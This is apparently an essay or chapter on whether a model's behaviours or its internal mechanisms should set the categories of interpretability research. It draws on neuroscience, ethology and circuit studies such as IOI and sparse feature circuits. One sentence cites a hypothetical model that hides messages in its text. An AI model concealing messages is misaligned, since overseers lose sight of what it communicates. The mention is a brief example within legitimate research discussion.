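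The first premise follows from the usual idea of a mechanism. A heart pumps blood, makes noise and adds weight to the body, but pumping counts as its function because physiologists want to explain circulation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*: the search for a mechanism typically begins with a phenomenon that somebody has identified and described. The label "Name Mover" also depends on the phenomenon being explained. It describes what a head contributes when the model completes sentences about Mary and John, and is of little use for describing what the head does on text without names.

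*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) describes a dispute that illustrates the second premise. It concerned the medial temporal lobe, a brain region best known for its role in memory. Subjects had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Some researchers reported that damage to the region made this harder when the objects were "complex", while others found no such effect. Bonnen and colleagues then ran the images from the earlier experiments through artificial vision networks. They found that subjects needed the region only when the network's representations were not enough to find the odd one out. This was true of some "complex" sets but not others, so the two camps had disagreed about the region's function partly because they used one word for different tasks. More careful lesion studies would not have resolved the disagreement. Behavioural research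 did not resolve it alone either, since Bonnen and colleagues used a model of vision to tell the tasks apart.

As for the third premise, an intervention shows that a component matters for whatever the experimenter measured. If the measure mixes two behaviours, a more precise intervention identifies more precisely which parts matter for the mixture. Krakauer and colleagues add that neuroscientists often use verbs such as "underlies" or "mediates" to hide the gap between such a result and an explanation of the behaviour. Saying that a circuit "is involved in" a behaviour only restates the experimental result.

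Language models are a good test of this premise because experimenters can already read every number in the network and set any activation to exactly the value they choose. Yet calculating a model's outputs from its equations does not explain them, as the attempted reduction of IOI showed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same point.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

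In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor. Early home computers such as the Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and used the wiring to build a simulation with 3,510 transistors, which was accurate enough to run games.

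Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing, because the simulation ran too slowly and lacked the hardware for a joystick. To imitate brain lesions, they went through every transistor, one at a time, forcing its input high so that it stayed permanently on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

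| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many, which makes no difference here.)

The 186 transistors that mattered to only one game implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Researchers who follow the conventions of lesion studies would find these transistors the interesting ones, because each seems necessary for a particular behaviour. They might conclude that some are "Donkey Kong transistors", a finding that Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

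Suppose that *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that subtracts before it draws its first frame. Breaking a transistor in the subtraction circuit then stops *Donkey Kong* but not the others, so experimenters might mistakenly label the transistor as specific to that game. If they add a fourth game that also subtracts before its first frame, breaking the same transistor stops two games, although the chip has not changed. The label depends on which games they chose and when they ended the test. Jonas and Kording therefore doubt that such findings would generalise to other games.

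Better data did not help Jonas and Kording, who had the chip's full wiring diagram and a record of every transistor's activity. A few transistors switched on and off at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, and a neuroscientist might have concluded that they control brightness. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that these transistors had no direct connection with brightness.

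They suggest that a better choice of behaviour would have helped. If the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step, lesions might have identified the parts that do arithmetic. Krakauer and colleagues go further and deny that ten seconds of a game without a player is behaviour. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would study how objects move on the screen, how the score changes and how the game responds to the joystick. She would then ask what the chip must do to produce this.

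The experiment is strong evidence for the second and third premises, but weaker evidence that studying behaviour would have produced the right categories. The games are natural units to anyone watching the screen, so a catalogue of what an Atari does would probably begin with them. "Addition" is a better category for this purpose because the chip contains an adder. A task analysis might have identified addition, since keeping score involves adding points, but neither group did one. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known that microprocessors have them. That knowledge would have come from computer engineering in general, and is behavioural only in a loose sense.

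### Cases where behavioural work came first

Krakauer and colleagues have better examples from biology. One is the barn owl, which has to work out how far to the left or right a sound is when it hunts in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to use this difference, in which signals from the two ears travel along delay lines towards a row of detectors. Each detector responds only when both signals arrive at the same moment. For a sound from the left, the signals arrive together at a detector where the left ear's signal has been delayed longer. The position of the active detector therefore gives the direction of the sound.

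Later experiments largely confirmed that owls have such a circuit. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone could have recognised it from anatomy and recordings without Jeffress's analysis of the problem. Gerbils turned out to use a different algorithm and circuit, but Krakauer and colleagues still regard this as one problem with two solutions. The discovery of a second mechanism therefore did not change how they classified the behaviour, partly because the physics of sound and the animal's need to locate things justify the category without reference to either brain.

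Behavioural experiments can also split a category. When experimenters disturb people's movements, for instance by rotating the visual feedback they receive, people gradually correct for the disturbance. By varying the instructions and the feedback, researchers found that several processes contribute to this correction, including learning from reward and deliberate strategy, although it looks like a single process of learning from errors. They could separate these processes without first knowing how the brain implements them.

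Richard Dawkins, whom Krakauer and colleagues quote, made a similar point in 1976 when he wrote that biologists inferred the major principles of genetics from external evidence long before they seriously considered the molecular structure of the gene. All these cases come from advocates of the approach, so they show that it can work, but not how often.

### Classifying movement from recordings

Jeffress needed insight into the owl's task. Computational ethology tries to classify behaviour with much less human judgement. Ethologists, who study how animals behave naturally, have long suspected that animals compose their behaviour from short, repeated movements. Datta (2019), in *Q&A*, describes Motion Sequencing, or MoSeq, a method that his laboratory developed to find these units in recordings of mice. It works as follows:

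1. A depth camera above the arena records the three-dimensional shape of the mouse's body, about 30 times a second.
2. Software cuts the mouse out of each image and rotates it to a standard orientation, so that a movement looks the same wherever in the arena it occurs.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, compresses each image into a few numbers. In a drug study, *Towards Preclinical Validation of Arbaclofen (R-baclofen) Treatment for 16p11.2 Deletion Syndrome*, ten numbers captured about 90 per cent of the variance in images of 80 by 80 pixels.
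4. A statistical model divides the resulting series into "syllables", each with its own characteristic movement.
5. The fitted model labels every frame with the most likely syllable.

The fourth step does the classifying. Within a syllable s, the mouse's pose in one frame predicts its pose in the next. In a simplified form:

x_t = A_s x_(t−1) + b_s + noise

Here x_t is the list of ten numbers for frame t, and A_s and b_s are constants that differ between syllables. A table of probabilities describes which syllables tend to follow which. Without being given a list of movements, the fitting procedure repeatedly adjusts the number of syllables, their constants and the times when one syllable changes to the next, to find the description that best accounts for the recording.

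A syllable, such as a particular kind of rearing or a bob of the head to the left, lasts about 300 milliseconds on average. About 40 syllables cover 95 per cent of what a mouse does in a typical half-hour session in a bare container. When mice smell a fox, they freeze and keep away from the source. Datta reports that they do this using the same syllables as in ordinary exploration, in a different order, though an observer would probably count freezing and avoidance as distinct fear behaviours.

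Krakauer and colleagues are sceptical of applying machine learning to masses of blindly collected recordings. They argue that a response counts as behaviour only if it matters in the animal's natural life, and that statistical regularity cannot establish this. Datta partly agrees, listing as a limitation of the method that it is often hard to tell what a change in a syllable means for the animal. People who want to classify behaviour first therefore disagree about whether good categories are based on recurring patterns or on what the behaviour achieves.

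### The equivalent for text

Language models have no natural habitat to survive in, so their behaviours cannot be tested directly by what they achieve there. The training text, or the requests people make, could stand in for the habitat. Indirect object identification (IOI) is a poor example of a behaviour by either standard, because neither consists mainly of sentences like "John gave a drink to Mary".

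Searching for patterns in behaviour transfers to new architectures more easily than studying internal components does. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) argue for this approach by imagining the "Newformer", a model that outperforms every transformer and has a completely different architecture. Methods that rely on attention heads would probably be useless on it, but researchers could immediately check whether it copies from its prompt or gets stuck in repetition, as transformers do. Benchmarks would not be enough, because they only measure success at tasks that somebody has already thought of. Researchers had to look at what GPT-2 wrote to discover that it will summarise an article if "TL;DR" is added after it, because benchmark scores could not have shown this.

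Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a rule that takes a prompt and predicts some feature of the output, such as whether the model will fall into a loop. A rule is informative to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the output:

information = H(output) − H(output | prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" to half of a set of questions and "no" to the other half, so that H(output) is 1 bit. A rule that is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer it predicts, leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so provides 0.53 bits of information. If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, the most informative rule of all is a copy of the model, which explains nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore prefer rules that are also short, and look for the rule that minimises

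length of the rule + α × H(output | prediction)

where α sets how much extra length a gain in accuracy is worth. They offer this as a working definition, which is some way from a procedure like MoSeq.

Such a procedure might collect a large sample of prompts and outputs, turn the outputs into numbers, and fit a model that sorts them into recurring types. Each stage is harder for language models than for mice. A mouse in an empty container moves of its own accord, but a language model responds to a prompt, so whoever chooses the prompts has already done part of the classifying. It is also unclear what to record, since some studies count only the final output as behaviour and others include the intermediate steps (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

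Turning text into numbers is probably the worst problem. A study of movement can measure the position of the body, but text has no obvious counterpart. Word counts would mostly sort outputs by topic, and numerical representations from a second language model would bring in whatever categories that model had learned.

A piece of text can also show several behaviours at once. MoSeq gives each frame exactly one label, so in Datta's example, a mouse that walked while chewing gum would need a separate walking-and-chewing syllable. A refusal can be written in French, include an apology and quote the prompt, and a separate category for every such combination would soon be unmanageable. Holtzman and colleagues avoid this by letting behaviours combine. They imagine a model that can hide messages in its text, and treat the hiding as one behaviour, whether it occurs in a poem or in computer code.

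Neural network researchers have one large advantage over ethologists. They can run a model on the same prompt as often as they like, or change a single word and keep everything else the same.

### Whether prediction can settle the choice of units

Even a classification that uses only behaviour depends on what researchers measure and at what scale. MoSeq's camera records the top two-thirds of the mouse, so the syllables leave out most of what the limbs do. In *Vagal sensory neurons mediate the Bezold–Jarisch reflex and induce syncope*, six syllables turned out to be artefacts of a cable that blocked the camera's view. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* divided its data into 100 syllables and kept the 58 that covered 90 per cent of the frames. The length of a syllable depends on a setting, which *The dynamic state of a prefrontal–hypothalamic–midbrain circuit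 commands behavioral transitions* adjusted to match a separate estimate of how often the movement changed. The number of syllables also grows with the amount of data, and Datta accepts that there is no fixed number.

He replies that researchers can test such choices by prediction. They fit competing models to some of the recordings and compare how well each predicts the rest. In his laboratory's tests, syllables that unfold over time predicted behaviour better than simple clusters of poses. A model that switches between units also did better than one that treats movement as continuous. When the researchers gave MoSeq artificial data without any units, it did not find any. Someone who prefers other units can write them down as a model and test it the same way.

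This is a good answer to the objection that all classifications are equally arbitrary, but it works only for classifications of the same data. A model of limb movements and a model of body posture predict different things, so researchers cannot use accuracy to decide whether to record limb movements or posture. Researchers also want more than accuracy. Datta expects that a deep neural network would predict mouse behaviour better than MoSeq, but he prefers MoSeq because people can understand its units.

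He also supports the syllables with evidence from the brain. Activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, tracks which syllable a mouse is performing, and damage there changes the order of the syllables but not the syllables themselves. Datta calls the neural correlates "a powerful implicit validation" of the method. They may well validate it, but a researcher who relies on them gives up part of the claim that behavioural evidence is enough.

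For language models, prediction can at least rule out some categories. "GPT-2 Small picks the indirect object" and "GPT-2 Small picks the name that occurs once" imply the same answers on the original IOI templates, but not on prompts that repeat both names. On those prompts, the first rule implies that the model should still be right nearly every time, while the second gives no reason to expect better than chance. The model's error rate is just under a quarter, which fits neither rule. The outputs alone are enough to show this, even though the idea for the prompts came from studying the circuit.

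## The view that mechanisms should set the categories

Some researchers would use circuits to settle which episodes count as the same behaviour. On this view, a category drawn from behaviour is a guess about which episodes have a common cause, and researchers should revise the guess once they know the causes. People who hold this view can accept independence of definition but not independence of boundaries.

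### Why a common cause matters

Nobody can test a model on every prompt, so a category has to support generalisation from its tested members to the rest. Kim thought "jade" failed this requirement. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, traces the requirement to the nineteenth-century philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, who thought a scientific classification should group things so that people can make true general statements about them.

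Systems that produce similar outputs in some situations may behave differently in others. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, appeared to do arithmetic, but he was watching for small head movements that his questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right answer. He did about as well on their questions as someone who could calculate, but anyone who knew his method could have predicted that he would fail if he could not see the questioner.

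Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, use Hans to illustrate the risk of lumping together things that behave alike for different reasons. They also note that investigators discovered his method through behavioural tests. Hans therefore shows that the mechanism determines how far a category extends, but not that finding this out requires looking inside. The case for looking inside is stronger for language models, because there are far more possible prompts and people may not think of the ones that would reveal the mechanism.

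The philosopher Richard Boyd gave this reasoning a general form. He held that a natural kind (a category that scientists discover rather than invent) is a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because of some mechanism. If he is right, categories should be based on mechanisms. *In Response to Craver* (2016), a critical essay, quotes two such rules from the philosopher Carl Craver. The splitting rule is to divide a cluster if more than one mechanism explains it, so that each part has a single mechanism. The lumping rule is to merge supposedly distinct kinds if the same mechanism explains them.

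Suppose that GPT-2 Small used one set of heads for half of the IOI templates and a set that worked differently for the other half. The splitting rule would divide IOI into two behaviours. If one of those sets also completed sentences that don't involve giving, the lumping rule would merge that task with the half of IOI that the set handles, and the merged category would no longer have much to do with indirect objects.

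### How neuroscientists divided memory

The standard example of splitting is memory. A patient known as H. M. had an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons removed the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. Afterwards he could still read, learn new skills and remember much of his childhood, but he could no longer retain new facts or events. Neuroscientists call what he lost declarative memory and what he kept procedural memory. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, reconstructs the argument that they are different kinds:

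1. Damage can disrupt declarative and procedural memory independently.
2. If damage can disrupt two phenomena independently, they have distinct mechanisms.
3. So declarative and procedural memory have distinct mechanisms.
4. Instances of a natural kind have only one mechanism, and where there are two mechanisms there are two kinds.
5. So declarative and procedural memory are two kinds.

Psychologists had drawn the distinction before H. M.'s case, which, according to Craver, seemingly removed any doubt about it. In this example, then, a mechanism confirmed a division that people had already proposed on other grounds.

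Step 2 is open to doubt. Craver cites 1995 work by David Plaut, who argued that categories of memory can be disrupted independently even when they share a single neural network. Likewise, if ablating one attention head harms one task and ablating another harms a second task, the tasks may still share a circuit.

Craver focuses mainly on step 4, which he thinks is true only within limits. He compares the memory argument with one by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran. A disc looks larger when small circles surround it, yet people who reach for it open their fingers by the right amount. Conscious vision and reaching therefore seem to use separate systems, and Ramachandran concluded that the single self is an illusion. The evidence for separate mechanisms is about as good here as it is for memory, but Craver thinks we can resist the conclusion. A frog also contains countless mechanisms, and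 no biologist has proposed splitting "frog" into many kinds because of them. He suggests that the rule applies to activities, such as remembering, but not to entities, such as frogs and selves. Identifying an indirect object is an activity, so the rule can apply to it.

Another limit is that duplicate mechanisms do not lead us to split a kind. Either kidney can fail while the other keeps working, but physiologists do not speak of two kinds of filtering. Craver concludes that we are willing to split a kind only if we can also tell the parts apart by their circumstances and their history. Declarative and procedural memory pass this test. People acquire declarative memory from facts and events and procedural memory by doing things, and procedural memory appears earlier both in evolution and in a child's development. A network's history would be its training, and two circuits might form at different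 stages of it.

In IOI, the Duplicate Token heads and the Induction heads supply the same signal by different routes, so the unrestricted rule seems to imply that the model has two behaviours. Under Craver's restriction it has one, at least until somebody finds prompts on which the model depends on only one of the routes. That result is more sensible, but it makes the categories depend on behavioural evidence again, because the circumstances in which a circuit operates include the prompts that activate it.

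Mechanisms can also be a reason to merge categories. Felipe De Brigard and Kourken Michaelian have argued that remembering an episode and imagining one belong to the same kind because one cognitive system underlies both. Camillo, in *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis*, restates this as a claim about brain mechanisms, and thinks the evidence for it is less conclusive than its supporters say. *Is memory a natural kind?* (2011) argues that the different memory systems determine the kinds of memory, so memory as a whole is not a natural kind. The two positions are compatible, because the everyday category "memory" could be too broad, since it covers several mechanisms, and also too narrow, since it excludes the imagining that one of those mechanisms also supports.

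### What mechanisms leave undecided

In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) doubts that mechanisms alone can settle which categories to use. He argues that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into deciding which mechanisms define a kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

Francken and colleagues use magnets to explain the last two questions. Lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets become magnetic in different ways, so they share one mechanism under a broad description but have three under a detailed one. No two mechanisms in living things match atom for atom, so biologists must ignore some differences to have any general categories. The question about boundaries is whether an electromagnet's power source is part of the magnet or only a condition for its working, and the physical description of the causes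 is the same either way.

Wang and colleagues made both kinds of decision about the IOI circuit. They classed three different heads as Name Movers, treated the MLP blocks as background and chose a cut-off for the Backup heads.

*In Response to Craver* proposes making sameness objective by counting mechanisms as the same whenever they produce the same effects, whatever their components. But the mechanism-first view would then lose its main use, because two circuits that both output the right name would count as the same mechanism, and finding them could never be grounds for splitting IOI. A defender of the view should probably accept some human judgement instead, and reply that this judgement is constrained. Francken and colleagues allow several classifications for different purposes but require each to respect the causal structure of the world. They also call the mechanism-first view circular,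 since researchers need a behaviour to decide what belongs to a mechanism.

### Brain scans and the categories of psychology

Neuroscientists have argued about this under the name "cognitive ontology" since brain imaging became common. A cognitive ontology is the list of mental capacities and processes that a theory assumes. Cathy Price and Karl Friston started much of the current debate with *Functional Ontologies for Cognition* (2005). They observed that tasks any psychologist would consider distinct, such as naming pictures, distinguishing braille patterns and deciding whether words rhyme, activate the same brain regions. One such region, on the underside of the left hemisphere, was widely known as the visual word form area because it responds when people read. Price and Friston proposed naming it for what all the tasks that activate it have in common, and suggested "sensorimotor integration".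 Their label covers more of the data, but it is too general to tell us much about what the region contributes to reading.

In *Mapping Mental Function to Brain Structure* (2010), Russell Poldrack imagined nineteenth-century scientists with brain scanners. They would have looked for the mental faculties people believed in at the time, such as benevolence, and found brain activity for them, because almost any comparison between two tasks shows a difference in activity somewhere. Finding activity for a category is therefore no evidence that the category is a good one. Poldrack thought researchers should look for selective associations, in which a region is active during one mental process and not others, so that they could infer the process from the activity.

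His argument also applies to circuits. A search that keeps adding edges until the circuit is faithful enough will normally find one for any dataset on which the model does well. Finding a faithful circuit therefore does not justify the category any more than finding a patch of activity on a brain scan does.

Agatha Lenartowicz, Donald Kalar, Eliza Congdon and Poldrack applied the idea of selectivity in *Towards an Ontology of Cognitive Control* (2010). Cognitive control is the ability to direct one's thoughts and actions towards a goal, and psychologists divide it into components. The researchers took published imaging results from the BrainMap database and grouped them by the process under study: working memory, response selection, response inhibition, task switching, or cognitive control in general. They then trained a classifier to identify each result's group from its pattern of brain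 activity. If two of these names refer to the same brain processes, the classifier should confuse them.

Categories such as working memory and response inhibition could be told apart, but task switching could not be separated from the others. Lenartowicz and colleagues suggested that some components of cognitive control may be more real than others. This kind of test is attractive because a category can fail it.

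But a failure has other possible explanations. Each point in a brain scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so two mechanisms in the same area may look like one. Experiments on task switching also require people to remember rules and suppress responses, so their scans would resemble the others even if switching had its own mechanism. And the classifier could only test categories that psychologists had already named. Khalidi rejects the standard itself, arguing that the validity of a psychological category does not depend on its matching a neural structure, and that we should expect many correlations between the two but no wholesale identity.

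Research on neural networks does not face the measurement limits of brain scans. Several research teams have also tried to work without a list of behaviours named in advance. They first group a network's predictions or divide up its parameters, and then ask what each group does.

### Grouping predictions by gradient

Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark made an early attempt in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). To explain why the average error of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, they hypothesised that models acquire abilities in discrete units, called quanta, starting with those that are useful most often. The average error would then fall smoothly because it combines many small, sudden improvements.

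To look for quanta in a small language model from the Pythia family, they assumed that predictions which use the same quantum depend on the same parameters. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on a large collection of ordinary text and record its loss on each token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
2. Keep the tokens with a loss below 0.1, to which the model gave a probability of more than about 90 per cent. Discard those it could have predicted by copying a sequence from earlier in the passage.
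3. For each of 10,000 remaining tokens, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. This is a long list of numbers that describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter.
4. Measure how similar the directions of these gradients are for every pair of tokens.
5. Sort the tokens into 400 clusters, so that tokens with similar gradients tend to end up together.

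For tokens i and j with gradients g_i and g_j, the similarity is calculated in two stages:

c_ij = (g_i · g_j) / (|g_i| |g_j|)

s_ij = 1 − arccos(c_ij) / π

Two gradients that point the same way have s = 1. At an angle of 60 degrees, c is 0.5 and s is about 0.67, and at a right angle s is 0.5. The measure is based on the fact that a small step η against g_i changes the loss on token j by about −η(g_i · g_j). Training on one prediction therefore improves the other if their gradients are similar, but makes almost no difference to it if they are at right angles.

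Some of the clusters were easy to interpret. One consisted of continuations of numerical sequences, such as the next number in a list. Another consisted of line breaks in text with a fixed line width, where the model has to track roughly how long the current line is. The line-break cluster is among the best evidence for the mechanism-first view, because few people listing a language model's behaviours would have thought of it.

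However, a gradient describes which parameters would change a prediction, which is not quite the same as the computation that produced the prediction. The gradient also depends on which token was correct, so a cluster may form around a common output instead of a common mechanism. The researchers chose the text, the threshold and the number of clusters, and they excluded copying, a much-studied behaviour. With 40 clusters instead of 400, some of the behaviours would have merged.

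Because the method uses the loss, its unit of behaviour is the prediction of a single token, whereas a refusal or an apology takes many tokens. The method could find the tokens that typically begin a refusal, but it cannot represent the refusal as one episode. A person also had to read the clusters and decide that one of them was about line width.

### Behaviours found with sparse features

Samuel Marks, Can Rager, Eric Michaud and colleagues extended this approach in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Their circuits consist of features instead of attention heads. To obtain the features, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

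x = b + f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + ... + f_n v_n + ε

Here b is a constant, each v is a direction in the dictionary, each f is the strength of that direction on the current input, and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to capture. Training penalises large values of f, so most of them are zero on any given input. People can often tell what a direction responds to from the texts that activate it, but they can rarely do this for a whole attention head.

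To find behaviours automatically, Marks and colleagues clustered contexts from ordinary text, using a variant of the gradient method that can also compare contexts by their active features. They then treated each cluster as a task dataset and built its circuit from the features and connections whose average attribution scores exceeded a threshold. This produced thousands of clusters, each with its own circuit, without anyone writing a prompt.

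In one cluster, the model continues patterns such as "A3 ... A4". One feature detects that "A" has occurred before and carries forward the number that followed it, and another adds one to that number. In a second cluster, the model predicts the word "to". One feature promotes "to" after words that can take an infinitive, and another promotes it after the object of a verb or preposition. Judging by the circuit, the model seems to predict "to" for two different grammatical reasons, which makes this cluster a natural candidate for splitting.

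Another experiment by Marks and colleagues supports the mechanism-first view better than the clusters do. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. No behavioural test on this data can show whether the classifier detects profession or gender, because both give the same answers. The researchers found the features the classifier relied on, examined what each one responded to, and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier's accuracy at identifying profession then rose from about 62 to 88 per cent on biographies in which profession and gender were unrelated.

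The researchers needed the second set of biographies to measure the improvement, and it would also have exposed the problem. But researchers don't always have such data or know which data to collect. Here the features showed what was wrong before anyone had tested it, but not whether gender or profession was the right category. The classifier had used gender successfully throughout its training, and people decided that it should have been identifying professions.

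The automatic version also depends on behavioural choices, but they come earlier. The text used to train the autoencoders affects which features they learn, and dictionary size affects how finely they divide those features. The score is still the probability of the next token. Averaging over a cluster also assumes that its members share a circuit, an assumption that Rai and colleagues' data-driven method is meant to avoid.

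### Dividing up the parameters

Gradient clustering and feature circuits both start from what the network does on particular inputs. Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They write the network's parameters θ as a sum of components that each have as many entries as the network has parameters:

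θ = P_1 + P_2 + ... + P_C

There are infinitely many ways to do this, so they look for a sum that meets three conditions. The components must add up to the original parameters. On any input, a small number of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output. Each should also be simple, roughly meaning that it uses few independent directions in the network's activations. The training procedure estimates how much each component contributes to the output on an input, runs the network with only the few that contribute most, and adjusts the components to reduce the difference from the original output.

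This was expensive and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey proposed a cheaper version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They divide each weight matrix W into pieces of the simplest possible kind:

W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + ... + u_C v_Cᵀ

A piece reads one direction of its input (v) and writes one direction of its output (u). For each input x, a small auxiliary network estimates the importance g_c(x) of every piece, from 0 to 1. The procedure then multiplies the piece by a random number

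m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c

where r_c is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. A piece with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1, and the network's output should not change whichever it takes. Training rewards matching the original output under these random changes and penalises high importance, so it looks for pieces of which as few as possible matter on each input.

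Both papers tested their methods on toy networks for which the researchers knew what the mechanisms should be. One network compresses five input features into two dimensions and then recovers them, and the methods found one component for each feature. This is a fair first test, but the toy networks' inputs were made of separate features, so the right categories were clear in advance, which is not the case for language.

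Of the three approaches, this one relies least on behavioural categories. It needs no task dataset, and it compares the network's output with its original output instead of with correct answers. Behaviour still enters, because the output must stay the same on some collection of inputs and by some measure of difference. If the collection contained no French, the parts of the network that matter only for French would look unimportant on every input. The pieces would still have to add up to the original weights, so those parts would be included, but nothing in the training would separate them from one another. Researchers also choose the strength of the penalty on importance, which affects how finely the method divides the network.

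Even a perfect decomposition would list only parts, not behaviours. Bushnaq and colleagues leave grouping simple pieces into larger mechanisms as a further step. One could then define behavioural categories by grouping inputs according to which pieces matter for them. Suppose pieces 1, 2 and 3 matter for one prompt, pieces 1, 2 and 4 for a second, and pieces 1, 5 and 6 for a third. The first two prompts share two of their four distinct pieces, an overlap of 0.5, and each shares one of five with the third, an overlap of 0.2. If prompts count as the same behaviour when they overlap by at least 0.4, there are two behaviours. A threshold of 0.6 gives three, and a threshold of 0.1 gives one. The decomposition determines the overlaps, but someone still has to choose the threshold, which is Craver's problem of deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type.

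## The view that categories and circuits are revised together

Researchers can choose that threshold by trying several and keeping the one whose groups best predict how the model behaves on new prompts. They would then be using behavioural evidence to correct a classification based on mechanisms, and they can also do the reverse. Several philosophers think science normally works this way. In their view, neither classification has to come first, because both begin as rough guesses and researchers use each to improve the other. Anyone who holds this view about circuits accepts independence of definition, since researchers must be able to describe the behaviour at every stage, but rejects independence of boundaries.

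### Where the idea comes from

Patricia Churchland argued in *Neurophilosophy* (1986) that psychology and neuroscience should "co-evolve". Psychologists tell neuroscientists what needs explaining. Findings about the brain then lead psychologists to revise their categories, which changes what neuroscientists look for. She expected some everyday categories, perhaps including memory, to break up in the process. Any reduction would come late and would link the revised theories rather than the original ones. On this account, nobody needs a bridge law for IOI as the 2022 study defined it, because that can wait until the descriptions of the behaviour and the circuit have both settled.

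In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson call one step in this process "reconstituting the phenomenon". Researchers looking for a mechanism sometimes find that they have misdescribed what it does, and have to correct the description before they go on. Early geneticists, for example, wanted to explain how parents pass on visible traits such as eye colour. After George Beadle and Edward Tatum's experiments on bread mould in 1941, many geneticists came to describe a gene's effect as the production of an enzyme, with eye colour as a distant consequence. Rewriting "picks the indirect object" as "picks the name that has not recurred" would be a similar change.

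Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) calls the general pattern "epistemic iteration". People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early instruments because the liquid rose when things felt hotter. They later used those same instruments to correct their sense of touch. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one, but a thermometer gives the same reading in both cases.

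Chang also describes how physicists chose between thermometers that disagreed, without knowing the true temperature. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings, while air thermometers agreed closely. An instrument could fail this test even though the test did not assume that any instrument was right.

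### The cycle of tasks, capacities and mechanisms

Francken and colleagues describe a similar process in neuroscience, which they break into three connected problems. The first, the operationalization problem, is how to tell which capacity a task measures. In the stop-signal task, people press a key when they see a picture unless a signal tells them not to. In the Simon task, they may have to press a button on the left in response to something on the right. Psychologists use both to measure "response inhibition", but the Simon task could equally well measure how people select a response. Agreement between the two tasks helps settle the question only if researchers have already decided that both measure the same thing.

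A natural way to decide is to check whether both tasks use the same neural mechanism. As with the magnets, researchers must then choose how much detail to ignore (the abstraction problem) and which parts to include (the boundary problem). They make these choices by looking at tasks again. In a study of brain damage, for instance, a region counts as part of the mechanism if damage to it makes people worse at the task. Francken and colleagues call this loop the "cycle of kinds".

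The boundary problem can affect what researchers conclude about circuits. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the IOI circuits of two versions of a model, one of which had adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes). Whether the adversarially trained model has the smaller circuit depends on how faithful the circuits must be. The two are the same size at 85 per cent faithfulness, but at 90 or 95 per cent the adversarially trained model needs substantially fewer of the graph's 32,491 edges.

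Francken and colleagues accept that the reasoning is circular but deny that the circle is vicious, because researchers may end up with a different task from the one they started with. Their example is how the brain uses expectations to interpret unclear images. One proposal was that it suppresses the signal it expected, so that only surprises get through. Another was that it strengthens the expected signal. Both count as "using predictions to improve perception" under a broad description, but they are different mechanisms under a detailed one. Kok and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment in which sounds indicated which pattern to expect, and the results favoured strengthening. This gave researchers a reason to use the detailed description, at least for now.

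The cycle stops when tasks, capacities and mechanisms fit together without being forced to. Francken and colleagues admit that such a fit may be stable only because nobody has thought of a better scheme. A more immediate risk is that researchers will get a good fit by discarding the cases that don't fit.

### Development as further evidence

One way to reduce that risk is to add evidence from a source other than task performance or the finished mechanism. Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, propose looking at how a capacity develops. They start from how biologists classify body parts. A human arm, a whale's flipper and a bat's wing do different jobs but are homologous, meaning they are versions of one forelimb inherited from a common ancestor. A dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin look alike and do the same job, but biologists count them as different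 traits because they differ in structure and origin.

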